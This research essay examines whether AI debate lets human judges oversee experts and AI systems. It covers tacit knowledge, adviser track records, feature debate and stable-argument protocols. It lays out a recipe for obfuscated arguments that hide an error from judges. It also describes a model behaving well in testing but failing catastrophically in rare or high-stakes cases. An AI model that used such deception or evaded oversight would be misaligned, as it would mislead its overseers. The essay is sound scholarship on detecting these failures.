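Newman's probabilities are too numerous to list, and nobody has a rule for adding them up. Polanyi's cyclists and pianists lack access to what they rely on. Barnes and Christiano mainly describe missing concepts, and so does Wentworth in his example of the lawyer and the business owner. If Fodor is right, there could be as many considerations as a person has beliefs, and the weight of each depends on the others.

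Each of these problems would need a different remedy. More time or a better summary helps with a long list of considerations, and training helps with concepts the judge lacks. If experts cannot see their own reasons, somebody else may be able to find them. None of these remedies provides a rule for weighing one consideration against another.

### From "nobody has stated it" to "it cannot be stated"

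Most of the evidence so far consists of people trying and failing to state their reasons. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, draws the stronger conclusion that some knowledge cannot be put into rules. In the 1980s, engineers built programs called expert systems by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if–then rules. Large language models (LLMs) can do much more than those programs could. Cheng argues that any set of readable rules describing everything a language model does would itself be an expert system, and that no such set exists because expert systems are weaker than language models.

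The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. When Cheng identifies the rules with an expert system, the term covers any set of readable rules, but the historical record covers only the systems that people built. In those systems, rules drawn from interviews with specialists fell short. The same result would also be expected if specialists had no access to their own reasons.

Cheng's second argument is that tacit knowledge is hard to write down because of its structure. The example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has used, which depends on the earlier angle of his wrist. According to Cheng, no set of separate rules can capture quantities that continuously determine one another. The usual explanation is instead that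 there is too much to write down. The sociologist Harry Collins, for instance, held that the physics of cycling can in principle be fully explained, but that people compute too slowly to use it while riding.

But short equations often relate several changing quantities. Polanyi gave one for cycling. A rider who starts to tip over must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. Polanyi rightly argued that the formula is useless to a rider. But a judge only has to check, and an observer with measuring instruments could use the formula to check whether a rider had turned sharply enough.

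A language model is a counterexample to the claim that such knowledge cannot be written down. Its billions of parameters all influence one another, but the model is still a finite list of numbers and a sequence of arithmetic operations on them. Someone could write out every step that led to an answer, and each step would be easy to check. However, the full record would be far too long to read, and a reader would not learn from it why the answer is right. Cheng's structural obstacle therefore becomes one of length and intelligibility, which is serious but may vary from one decision to the next.

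Cheng's argument also requires rules that describe a model's behaviour on every input, whereas a judge in a debate needs only a justification for one answer. Nobody can give a full set of rules for how Claude Fable 5 does mathematics, but a student can check its counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in a few minutes. The same reply applies to Polanyi's claim that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable". The student relies on tacit skills to read the formulas and multiply out the brackets, but already has those skills.

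### Which of the four reasons survives

A lack of access to one's own reasons is the weakest of the four. In Lazarus and McCleary's experiment, the participants could not say which syllables made them expect a shock, but the experimenters had a short list of those syllables, which anyone could have compared with the participants' reactions. Barnes and Christiano likewise accept that an honest debater may have to give an argument quite different from the reasoning that led to the answer. In Newman's example, most people could not have said what their certainty that Great Britain is an island rested on, but they could have proved it to a doubter by sailing round the coast.

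A judge may be unable to check a justification because they lack a concept it uses, but another judge may have that concept, or the first may learn it. Polanyi mentioned that medical students struggle for weeks before they learn to see the true shapes in a lung X-ray. A hospital board that can't assess a surgical team's readiness can appoint a member who can. Supplying the missing concept is harder when it comes from an AI system and no person has ever learned it, or when the only evidence for it is a large number of past cases. Even then, the obstacle is the time and effort needed to teach the concept, which may shrink as judges learn or get better tools.

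The number of considerations matters less if there is a rule for combining them. The prime-counting debate could stay short because everyone agreed that the counts had to add up. Newman compared his unwritten summing-up to adding the plus and minus terms of an algebraic series. If every consideration had an agreed value, Alice and Bob could argue about one subtotal, and the judge could ignore the rest. Newman's difficulty was that people disagree about the values of the terms.

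The remaining problem is the missing rule, and the historians are the clearest evidence of it. They were all experts who used public sources and argued in print for years, and some of them even stated the assumptions that divided them. Henry Fynes Clinton, a chronologist of ancient Greece, thought that historians should accept the people named in early traditions as real unless there was a reason to reject them. Lewis wanted to apply the same rules of evidence to early Rome as to modern history. Readers could see from these principles exactly where the two men differed, but not which principle to adopt.

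In a debate, this disagreement would reappear as a leaf question about whether the smaller claims together support the answer. Without an agreed rule for weighing those claims, the judge has to weigh them all together, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary. A trustee in Damariscotta could accept every figure about births, staffing and driving times and still be unable to show that Alice had weighed them better than Bob.

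This doesn't prove that such a rule can never exist. When similar decisions come up often and their results become known, people can look for a rule that fits the record. That is harder for judgments about early Rome, where there will be no new cases, or for a town's decision to close its only maternity ward, which it makes only once.

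## The case for checking the adviser's record instead

A judge who cannot follow an expert's reasons can still count how often the expert has been right. On this view, a decision can be justified without an argument if it comes from a person or system that has proved reliable in decisions of that kind. A trustee in Damariscotta would ask how many of a midwife's past alarms were real and how many emergencies she missed, instead of asking her to explain her latest alarm. The trustee can do this because the midwife's record is short and anyone can check it.

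### Beliefs justified by where they come from

The philosophical form of this view is reliabilism. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) rejected the common assumption that anyone with a justified belief can state the reasons for it. He argued that whether a belief is justified depends on what caused it. In one of his examples, a fraudulent logic teacher tells a man called Humperdink that any statement joining at least 40 claims with "or" is very probably true. Humperdink believes one such statement for that reason. One of its claims happens to be "I exist", so the statement must be true whenever he believes it, but he has not noticed this. Goldman concluded that the belief is unjustified, because a faulty process produced it.

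Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that generally produces true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, which covers many or all uses of a method, from local reliability, which covers situations closely linked to the one at hand. A trustee needs to know how reliable an adviser is in situations like the current one, but can usually count only the adviser's overall record.

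Rabinowitz (2006), in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, examines an objection based on clairvoyance. If somebody had a reliable power to see distant events, many people would still deny that the resulting beliefs were justified. A long public record of successes would remove much of that doubt. Requiring such a record goes further than Goldman did, since he left open whether people with justified beliefs know that they are justified. But a trustee who relies on someone else's judgment needs evidence that it is reliable.

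The other objection, the generality problem, is that the theory needs a correct description of the process behind a belief, and several descriptions always fit. A midwife's alarm can be described as a clinical judgment, a judgment by someone with twenty years' practice, or a judgment about a twin birth at the end of a night shift. Each category may have a different success rate, and the record does not show which one to use.

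### Where experience produces skill

The psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when expert intuition deserves trust. They came to the question from opposite sides. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell how each would perform, even after results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless. Klein had studied fire commanders, who made good decisions without comparing options. They usually thought of only one plan, imagined how it would play out, and used it if they saw no problem.

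The two men expected to disagree but settled on the same two conditions for trusting an expert's judgment. The environment must be regular enough to predict, and the expert must have had a good opportunity to learn its regularities. The expert's own confidence is not a reliable guide. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, also argue that expertise requires immediate and accurate feedback. A regular environment can still involve luck. For example, a good poker player loses many hands but wins more over a year than a bad one.

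Some hospital work meets both conditions. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who recognised dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. The tests could then show the nurses whether they had been right. A board that closes a maternity ward gets much poorer feedback. Results take years, many other things change in the meantime, and nobody sees what would have happened if the ward had stayed open.

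Even respected experts often have no record of measured results. Chess players have ratings based on wins and losses, but researchers who study experts at work mostly rely on colleagues' opinions to identify them, such as the view that a fire would not have spread as far under another captain. If colleagues share an expert's mistaken belief, they will admire the wrong decisions it leads to.

When researchers count successes, experts may do badly. Kahneman and Klein recount how Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in 1954 and found that simple statistical formulas predicted better than people, mostly clinical psychologists, in almost every case. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality tests, and fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments. On new patients the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, apparently because it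 treated identical cases identically. A judge who only wants the best record may therefore choose a formula, which is also easier to check than an expert.

### Scoring an adviser's probabilities

Many advisers give probabilities, and a single outcome rarely shows that a probability was wrong. Over many cases, a judge can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated adviser gives each of many events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen.

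Suppose a hospital hired ten doctors and five of them stayed for two years. Ann gave every doctor a 50% chance of staying. Ben gave five doctors an 80% chance, and four of them stayed. He gave the other five a 20% chance, and one of them stayed. Carl divided the doctors exactly as Ben did but gave the first group a 100% chance and the second 0%.

The Brier score measures how far such forecasts were from what happened. An outcome counts as 1 if the doctor stayed and 0 if not. The judge squares the difference between each forecast probability and its outcome, then averages the squares. Lower scores are better. Ben missed by 0.2 eight times and by 0.8 twice, so his score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Ann scores 0.25 because her forecasts, though perfectly calibrated, are useless for telling one doctor from another. Carl claimed certainty and was wrong twice, so he scores 0.20, which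 is worse than Ben.

The score also rewards honesty. If Ben believes that a doctor has an 80% chance of staying, he can expect a score of 0.16 if he says so and a worse score, 0.20, if he says 100%. But with only ten forecasts, someone who sorted the doctors by tossing a coin would match or beat Ben and Carl's eight correct about one time in 18.

### How long a record has to be

An adviser that fails 5% of the time has a 0.95ⁿ chance of getting through *n* independent cases without a failure. This chance first drops below 5% at 59 cases, so 59 successes in a row rule out a failure rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 successes in a row, and 0.1% takes 2,995. The number needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate. If the adviser fails once, ruling out a 5% failure rate takes 93 cases instead of 59.

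A midwife who attended all of Lincoln's 130 or so births a year would reach 59 births in under six months and 299 in a little over two years. But a consultant who had advised on all 238 closures of rural maternity units between 2010 and 2022, and had been right every time, would still fall short of 299 cases.

The arithmetic also holds only if the cases are independent, the next decision resembles them, and somebody can recognise a failure. If 59 closures all went well because of the same state subsidy, for example, they are closer to one independent case than to 59.

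### Making a model generalise as people would

AI systems learn from far more cases than any midwife, but a good record on those cases doesn't show what a model will do with different ones. In *Learning the prior* (2020), Christiano considered a model that was trained on forecasts from the last few years and must now answer questions about the coming years. Many patterns fit the old data equally well, and which one the model adopts depends on its prior, the expectations it brings to the data. In a neural network, the prior depends on technical details such as which pattern training finds most easily. Christiano wanted to replace this prior with a human one.

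If the old data were few enough, people could study them, answer a random sample of the new questions, and train a model to imitate those answers. The model would then answer only questions like the ones it had trained on, and people would have done the generalising. When there are billions of old cases, they need a summary, which Christiano called Z. The procedure is as follows:

1. A search proposes a Z, such as a few pages of background assumptions, rules for extending trends and estimates of important numbers.
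2. People judge how plausible Z is in itself.
3. Taking Z as true, people look at past cases one at a time and say how likely each actual outcome was. A model learns to imitate these judgments, so that it can cover all the cases.
4. The search keeps the Z with the highest value of log P(Z) + Σ log P(outcome | question, Z), where the sum runs over the past cases. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.
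5. People use the winning Z to answer a sample of the new questions, and a model learns to imitate them and answers the rest.

Beth Barnes, Christiano's co-author on the debate experiments, developed a simpler version called imitative generalisation. In an interview with Filan (2021), she discussed how it could add to debate. Her example was a model that has to recognise dog breeds. All the huskies in the labelled photographs stand on snow, but some in the new photographs stand on grass. The descriptions "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is any picture with a white lower half" fit the labelled photographs equally well, so the choice between them depends on how plausible people find each one. If people find the first 1,000 times as plausible, it scores 1,000 times higher, and they will then use it to recognise a husky on grass.

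Imitative generalisation combines a record with an argument. People can trust Z, a human-readable set of hypotheses, partly because it fits past cases and partly because it makes sense to them. They can then check whether a particular forecast follows from it. This could help debate handle knowledge that a model has gained from a vast number of examples, because the debaters could cite Z instead of putting every example in the argument tree.

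Christiano's two main concerns were that searching for Z might be much harder than ordinary training, and that answers based on a few pages would be no better than a person could give after reading them. He therefore suggested letting Z grow into a library, perhaps trillions of words long, which another model would produce piece by piece on request. The plan depends on debate working, because two debaters would argue about what the library implied for each question and the judge would read only the passages they cited.

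It also requires people to judge how plausible the whole library is. *Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022) addresses that problem, and *Notes on learning the prior* (2022) explains it in detail. If a library contains 1,000 independent statements, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about one in 23,000. If all 1,000 are rewordings of one such statement, the chance is 99%. The library's plausibility therefore depends on how its statements are related, but a person can consider only a few at a time.

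Sorting the statements into unrelated groups doesn't solve this. Irving imagined starting from a sentence about huskies and changing it slightly, repeatedly, until it became the claim that ripe tomatoes are usually red. Each sentence is closely related to its neighbours, but the first and last are unrelated, and there is no natural place to divide the series.

Judging every small group of statements is not enough either. *Notes on learning the prior* shows this with a four-sided die. A slightly changed, stronger version of its example uses three statements about a roll: it is 1 or 2, it is 1 or 3, and it is 2 or 3. Each has a probability of one half, and any two are both true a quarter of the time, but all three are never true together. If the last statement is instead "it is 1 or 4", the probabilities for single statements and pairs stay the same, but all three are true together a quarter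 of the time. A dishonest debater could therefore point to the pairs as evidence that the original three statements can all be true.

About a year after his original post, Christiano was less optimistic about the library. A neural network's weights, the numbers inside it, are already a compressed form of the data. He now expected that a Z good enough to compete with the network would have to look much like those weights. In 2022, Irving also thought this was likely. In that case, people would have to read the network itself, which is the aim of interpretability, a separate field.

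In a comment on *Notes on learning the prior*, Irving saw two remaining ways to make such a system safe. Probabilities based on small groups of statements might be accurate enough to leave a safety margin. If not, researchers would need something like a solution to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, so that they could restrict the model to acting on knowledge people can interpret.

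### Repeated checks of a single claim

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, may seem to support the use of records, because it describes "verifiability without transparency". The user of a language model decides whether to accept a claim without seeing how the model reached it. But the method ignores the model's past performance and needs no data on calibration. The user makes repeated checks of one claim, so the paper belongs with the case for checkable steps. Its guarantees depend on five conditions:

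1. The claim is definitely true or false and stays fixed during the review.
2. Each check has a known limit on how often it passes a false claim, whatever the model answers.
3. The user carries out each check correctly with at least a known probability.
4. The user has time for enough checks.
5. If the claim is true, the model usually supplies what the user needs to check it.

In the paper's main example, an organiser checks a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has overlapping sessions, then picks one at random and compares it with the records. If there are 100 requirements and one fails, each check has a 1% chance of finding the failure. To accept the schedule with at most a 5% risk of error, the organiser therefore needs 299 checks that find no failure, the same number as for an adviser's record. If the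 organiser makes the comparison correctly only 90% of the time, the number rises to 332, far more than the 20 allowed in the example. Some claims are easier to check. A quick randomised test of whether someone has multiplied two tables of numbers correctly catches a wrong answer at least half the time, so five tests cut the risk of missing one to about 3% if the user makes no mistakes.

The paper's warning about average success rates counts against relying on records. Such a rate is not evidence for the third condition, because a model might present accurate answers in a way that makes them harder to check, and the limit on the user's mistakes has to hold even then. The paper also excludes contested judgments, and nobody has yet tested whether people can carry out its checks reliably.

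### Decisions that the record does not cover

Nobody has a record of closing Damariscotta's ward, but defenders of records can reply that parts of the decision recur. A recruiter has filled many posts, an ambulance service has timed many journeys, and a midwife has attended many births. In a debate, a leaf question that the trustees can't answer could go to whichever adviser has the best record on similar questions. This would help with many of the gaps that tacit knowledge leaves in an argument, but it wouldn't supply a record for weighing the answers against each other, which the trustees may do only once in their lives.

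Conditions may also change. A recruiter's successes from before obstetricians came to expect fewer on-call shifts are weak evidence of who will come to Damariscotta now. In an example from *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, one language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned another, Claude Sonnet 4.6, about its answers. On a set of difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers without a change and 15% of the wrong ones. On a harder exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Anyone who trusted Haiku's judgment on the harder exam because of its record on the science questions would have been badly misled.

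An adviser may also behave differently when more is at stake. People can fail under pressure. Kahneman and Klein note that the US Navy began a research programme on decisions under stress after one of its most advanced ships accidentally shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. An AI system might also deliberately behave well until a mistake can no longer be corrected.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, raised a version of this worry in reply to *Learning the prior*. Suppose a model trains on *N* questions and then answers ten times as many of the same kind. It can't distinguish training from real use, so it gives a catastrophic answer at random, on average once in every 10*N* questions. It would have about a 90% chance of giving no such answer in training, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in real use. Christiano agreed that his method controls only the average quality of answers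 and that rare failures need some other remedy, but he replied that without something like his method, people would not even know which answers were good.

A longer test would make Kokotajlo's random failures easier to catch, but it would not catch a model that can recognise high-stakes cases and misbehaves only in those. Such a model would behave well in every low-stakes case, whether the test had 59 or 59,000 of them.

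## Can a short exchange convey many weak pieces of evidence?

An adviser's record is a poor guide to a decision unlike any the adviser has made before, so the judge has to look at the evidence itself. When that evidence consists of many weak points, a short debate has room for only a few of them. Kovařík and Carey (2019) studied this problem in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, using a mathematical model called feature debate. The model leaves out most human failings, which makes it easier to see how much harm the length limit does by itself.

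### How a feature debate works

In this model, a world is an endless list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. One feature might be 1 if a particular doctor applied for a job and 0 if not. The question is about a quantity that depends on some of the features, such as the probability that a ward will find enough staff. Both debaters know the value of every feature, but the judge knows only how likely each combination of values is.

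Each debater states an answer, then reveals one feature per round. After *N* rounds the judge has seen 2*N* features and takes the average answer over all the worlds that match them. The debater whose answer is closer to that average wins. Neither gains by lying about a feature, because the opponent would point out the lie and the judge can check any one feature. The judge calculates perfectly, and its only mistake is to treat the revealed features as randomly chosen, when the debaters picked them to win.

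If the answer depends on at most *N* features, *N* rounds are enough, because an honest debater can reveal all of them whatever the opponent does. If it depends on one more, the honest debater runs out of turns, and an opponent who reveals only irrelevant features may cause the largest possible error. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause problems for debate.

The simplest case is a conjunction, a claim that holds only if every part of it holds. Suppose the answer is 1 if eleven features all equal exactly 1, and 0 otherwise. All eleven do equal 1, but the debate has ten rounds, so the honest debater can show only ten of them. If the judge thinks the last feature could be any number between 0 and 1, they will assign zero probability to it being exactly 1 and wrongly become certain that the answer is 0.

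In a parity question, the judge must decide whether the number of features equal to 1 is odd or even. If each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the judge stays at 50% until the last relevant feature is revealed, because that feature could always reverse the answer. Both debaters then do best by answering 50%, which is wrong by one half in every world. If 1s are rare, the judge instead feels confident after every turn and changes sides whenever another 1 appears. The vacation debate was a little like this, because each remark about the passport moved the judge between Alaska and Bali.

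A dishonest debater can also use distracting evidence, which means raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. For example, Bob might reveal that a hospital's landlord can end the lease at a month's notice. The judge loses confidence in the hospital, and Alice has to use a turn to show that the landlord has waived that right, even though the two facts together change nothing. If she needs several facts to reply, Bob's one remark uses up several of her turns.

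Comparing the judge's final beliefs under the two speaking orders can reveal such failures. In the model, the largest error is at least half the gap between those beliefs. For example, if the judge ends at 30% when Alice speaks last and 70% when Bob does, the largest error is at least 20 percentage points. But a debate can be badly wrong even when the judge reaches the same belief under both orders.

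### A hundred weak points against five stronger ones

This happens when the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that a judge who already knew the answer would learn nothing about one from another. Kovařík and Carey thought questionnaire replies from unconnected people fit this description well, and the pros and cons of a car fit it roughly.

Log-odds make many weak pieces of evidence easy to add up. The log-odds of a claim are the natural logarithm of its odds, which are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. They are 0 when the claim is as likely to be true as false, and positive when it is more likely to be true. Each independent piece of evidence adds or subtracts a fixed amount. A piece that adds 0.1 is about 1.1 times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false, and one that subtracts 0.4 is about 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the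 claim is false as if it is true.

Imagine that Alice says, correctly, that enough families will use the maternity ward in Damariscotta to keep it busy. The judge starts at even odds. Alice has 100 questionnaire replies worth 0.1 each, and Bob has five points worth 0.4 each on the other side, such as a report that young families are leaving the county. Taken together, the evidence comes to 10 − 2 = 8, a probability of more than 99.9%. The judge's belief depends on how many rounds the debate lasts:

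| Points from each side | Alice's total | Bob's total | Log-odds | Judge's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 20 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 95% |
| 100 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 99.97% |

After the fifth round Bob has only irrelevant points left, but Alice needs twenty rounds to catch up with him. In a five-round debate, neither debater lies, the judge adds up the evidence correctly, and the speaking order makes no difference. Both debaters know that the claim is almost certainly true, but because their reward depends on the judge's final probability, each does best by answering 18%. Training would teach a model to give users the same answer.

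A careful judge could at least avoid a wrong verdict by declining to rule, though that would leave the debaters' knowledge unused. If both sides lead with their strongest points, each unseen point is worth at most 0.1 for Alice or 0.4 for Bob. A judge who knows that 95 relevant points remain can work out that the full evidence might total anything from −39.5 to 8, so it could favor either side.

### Claims about the whole body of evidence

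One extension of their model that Kovařík and Carey considered especially promising would let debaters make high-level claims that an opponent can test. Alice could then claim to have 100 replies worth 0.1 each. Bob may pick any reply for the judge to inspect, and Alice loses if it is fake or worth less than she claimed. If it passes, the judge adds 10 for the whole set, subtracts Bob's 2, and reaches the right answer after reading a single reply.

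The spot check works even if Bob cannot tell which replies are fake, because each reply carries so little weight that many must be fake to change the conclusion. For the evidence to favour Bob overall, at least 81 of the 100 replies must be fake. One random check would then find a fake at least 81% of the time, and three checks would find one more than 99% of the time. If only ten replies were fake, a single check would probably miss them, but the remaining evidence would still come to 7, or a probability of 99.9%.

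All of this assumes the replies are independent. If 100 families copied the same letter from a campaign group, their replies might together add only 0.1 to the log-odds, bringing them to −1.9, a probability of 13%. Every spot check would still pass, because each reply would be genuine.

Bob can win that debate quickly by producing the campaign letter. His task is harder if some of the families read the same newspaper, others have the same doctor, and a few are cousins. Each connection slightly reduces the worth of the replies, so Bob's objection is also made up of many weak points. He could summarise it, as Alice summarised her evidence, but the judge cannot test his summary by reading one reply at a time. The judge also needs some reason to accept 0.1 as the worth of a reply, which raises Newman's problem of agreeing on the value of each consideration again.

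### What six pixels could show

In an early example, the digit experiment that Irving and colleagues ran in 2018, a few contested pixels conveyed a judgment that depends on many. No single pixel shows that an image is a 5, but the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the six pixels it saw, and from 48.2% to 85.2% when they chose four.

Making the liar commit to one false digit in advance helped because the honest debater had to separate only two digits at a time. If the image showed a 5 and the liar claimed an 8, the honest debater could choose pixels where the two digits differ. To win an image, the honest debater had to beat all nine possible lies, but could use different pixels against each. The lies that succeeded were mostly false claims of an 8 or a 9. Debaters could reveal only pixels with ink in them, so the honest debater could not point to the blank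 space where an 8 would have had a line. Ought's experts had a similar problem when they could rebut a claim only with quotations.

The result may not carry over to other decisions, for several reasons. The debaters could choose pixels but not fake them. The judge had learned how to weigh one pixel against another by training on labelled digits, while hospital trustees have no large set of past ward closures marked "right" or "wrong". The debaters were search programs that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge during those simulations.

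Handwritten digits also suit short debates, because a few well-chosen pixels can be strong evidence. But in the questionnaire example, even five carefully chosen replies add up to only 0.5, so Alice needs a claim about the whole set.

### Arguments in which nobody can find the error

Spot checks work well when a false conclusion requires many false points. They work badly when one false step is enough to ruin a long argument. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, which both debaters know to be wrong somewhere although neither can locate the error. Their recipe is roughly as follows:

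1. Choose a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
2. Make sure that it would support the answer if the judge accepted it, and that an honest debater might plausibly say it.
3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
4. Defend both of those statements in the same way, and keep going.

Alice can hide the error in her argument for a false claim by making the argument depend on a coin hidden in a box. She says that the coin shows heads, and that if it shows heads, her claim is true. If the coin shows heads, her second statement is false. If it shows tails, her first statement is false, and the second counts as true in formal logic because its condition is false. Exactly one of the two statements is false, but Bob cannot tell which without opening the box. Splitting both statements in a similar way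 gives four, and ten rounds of splitting give 1,024, of which still only one is false. A judge who inspects one of these at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

Factoring large numbers gives a more natural example. A quick test shows that the product of two large secret primes is not prime, but finding those primes may take an infeasible amount of computing. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a version in which a dishonest Alice says that the number is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers that could be factors into intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows from the quick test that she is wrong, but he would have to factor the number to say which interval contains a factor.

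Barnes and Christiano did not expect this particular example to cause real trouble. Bob could explain to the judge that searching for factors is much harder than checking the proof behind the quick test. If nobody has found an error in that proof, that is evidence that the proof is sound, but failing to find a factor is not evidence that none exists.

Their physics debates had no such giveaway. The questions involved an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, and the judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but missed at least one easy physics question. As far as the researchers could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. At the early branches of each tree, it was unclear which half held the mistake, and the only evident way to find it was to examine every step. The honest arguments were long too. Two had about thirty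 steps each when the researchers had written out less than half of the tree.

When one debater presents a long argument and the other says that it contains a mistake but cannot say where, the judge has little to distinguish an honest argument from a dishonest one. Every step of an honest argument is correct, but almost any step the judge checks in a dishonest argument will be correct too.

This is why the judge has to be nearly certain about leaf questions. In an argument with 100 independent steps that must all hold, an honest debater may say that each step is certain, while the opponent gives each a 99% chance, which implies only a 37% chance that the whole argument is sound. The judge looks at one step and has to decide whether it is certain or 99% likely, which a layperson can rarely do. For the whole argument to have even a 90% chance of being sound, each step must be about 99.9% likely.

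Barnes and Christiano had tried to make their rules handle uncertainty. If a judge picks the better forecast after each event, a debater who gives 99.99% to something with a 98% chance of happening will win 98% of the time. They therefore scored debaters by how well their probabilities matched the outcomes. They also let a debater give a probability for one claim assuming another claim is true. In the coin example, Bob could give each of Alice's two statements a 50% chance, but give the second no chance if the first is true. This lets him state accurately what he knows, but it still doesn't help the judge find the false statement.

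The physics debates don't show how often obfuscated arguments would arise. The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, and they studied only one field. In the discussion after *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one participant hoped that such arguments might be possible only in recognisable circumstances, because they need many steps that each have only a small chance of error. Another thought that mild cases were common when someone asks for the best option, since Alice may know that more work would turn up a better one. Giving Bob more time than Alice would often expose those cases.

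The same post explored a way for Bob to test whether Alice can answer the questions she relies on. In the factoring example, Bob could multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice which interval contains a factor. He knows the answer, so he can catch her if she claims to know it and gets it wrong. But the test problem has to look just like the original problems, or Alice can recognise it and admit ignorance only on the test. For some problems, making such a test is as hard as solving the problem itself.

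### Debating without finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a debate in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim where she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a question that a person can answer. Alice gains if Bob's estimate is off in the direction she named when compared with his later estimates or the person's answer. Otherwise she gains nothing or loses.

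Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts. One part is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true part, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that part into ten more, his next estimates are off by about one point. She earns almost nothing because she can't tell any better than Bob where he is seriously wrong. Bob can also express his certainty that one part is false, because he gives probabilities for combinations of parts as well as for single parts.

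This protects the judge from false arguments but makes some true ones harder to defend. If a true conclusion needs 100 steps, Bob can deny it by saying that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His estimate for each step is then off by only one percentage point, so Alice has little to gain from challenging any single estimate.

The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, where small errors in the subclaims can cause only small errors in the conclusion. The number ρ (rho) measures how much errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. If every subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong. An argument with 100 indispensable steps has a ρ of 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the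 favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

Alice also has to know the answers to her own subclaims. If she doesn't, or if her argument is unstable, Bob can still defeat false claims, but he may defeat true ones too. The guarantee against false claims holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The computing power it allows Bob also grows roughly eightfold with each additional subclaim in a round, so Alice can offer only a few at a time.

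Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that enough independent evidence for each claim can turn an unstable argument into a stable one, by combining the pieces of evidence in a vote. But the protocol does not check that the evidence is independent. If people rely on this method and the evidence is not independent, they also lose the protection against false arguments.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, proposed a simpler protocol. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, and Alice loses if he is right. If he doesn't object, he picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

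In their example, Alice says that two thirds of the published papers on some topic support her claim. If most of the papers do not support it, at least a quarter of those she counts as support must be wrong or misreported. Checking one of these at random catches her at least one time in four, and eleven checks catch her more than 95% of the time. If she instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single error would overturn the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so he objects and wins.

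When an argument has several levels, these chances multiply. With a ρ of 4 at each of three levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, so 191 debates give a 95% chance of catching it. If every claim rests on 99 others, checking everything would mean answering nearly a million questions. Unlike the 2025 protocol, this one gives a guarantee for each question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that learns about human judgment only by asking questions can do substantially better.

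By this measure, many weak pieces of evidence can be easier to defend than a long proof. Alice's 100 questionnaire replies have a ρ of only about 1.2, because most of them would have to be fake to reverse the conclusion. The short debate failed because she had to present the replies one at a time. If they are independent, the claim about the whole set means she no longer has to. A few indispensable steps are also acceptable, since three of them give a ρ of 3. But if a conclusion depends on a thousand such steps, the protocol takes almost as much work as checking them all.

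### Whether real decisions fit

Both protocols come with mathematical proofs, but neither paper tests its protocol on real arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the question of when real arguments are stable as an open problem. They hope most questions will turn out to be either precise, like mathematical proofs, which a computer can check, or tolerant of error, like conclusions drawn from a lot of noisy evidence.

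Reviews of research come fairly close to what the protocols need. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn. The reviewer discards studies with clear flaws, keeps randomised trials that last at least six weeks and measure final exam results, and combines them with a statistical formula chosen in advance. Bob can challenge how the reviewer treated one study, and an expert can judge that challenge without reading the others. Checking studies one at a time may still miss errors that many of them share.

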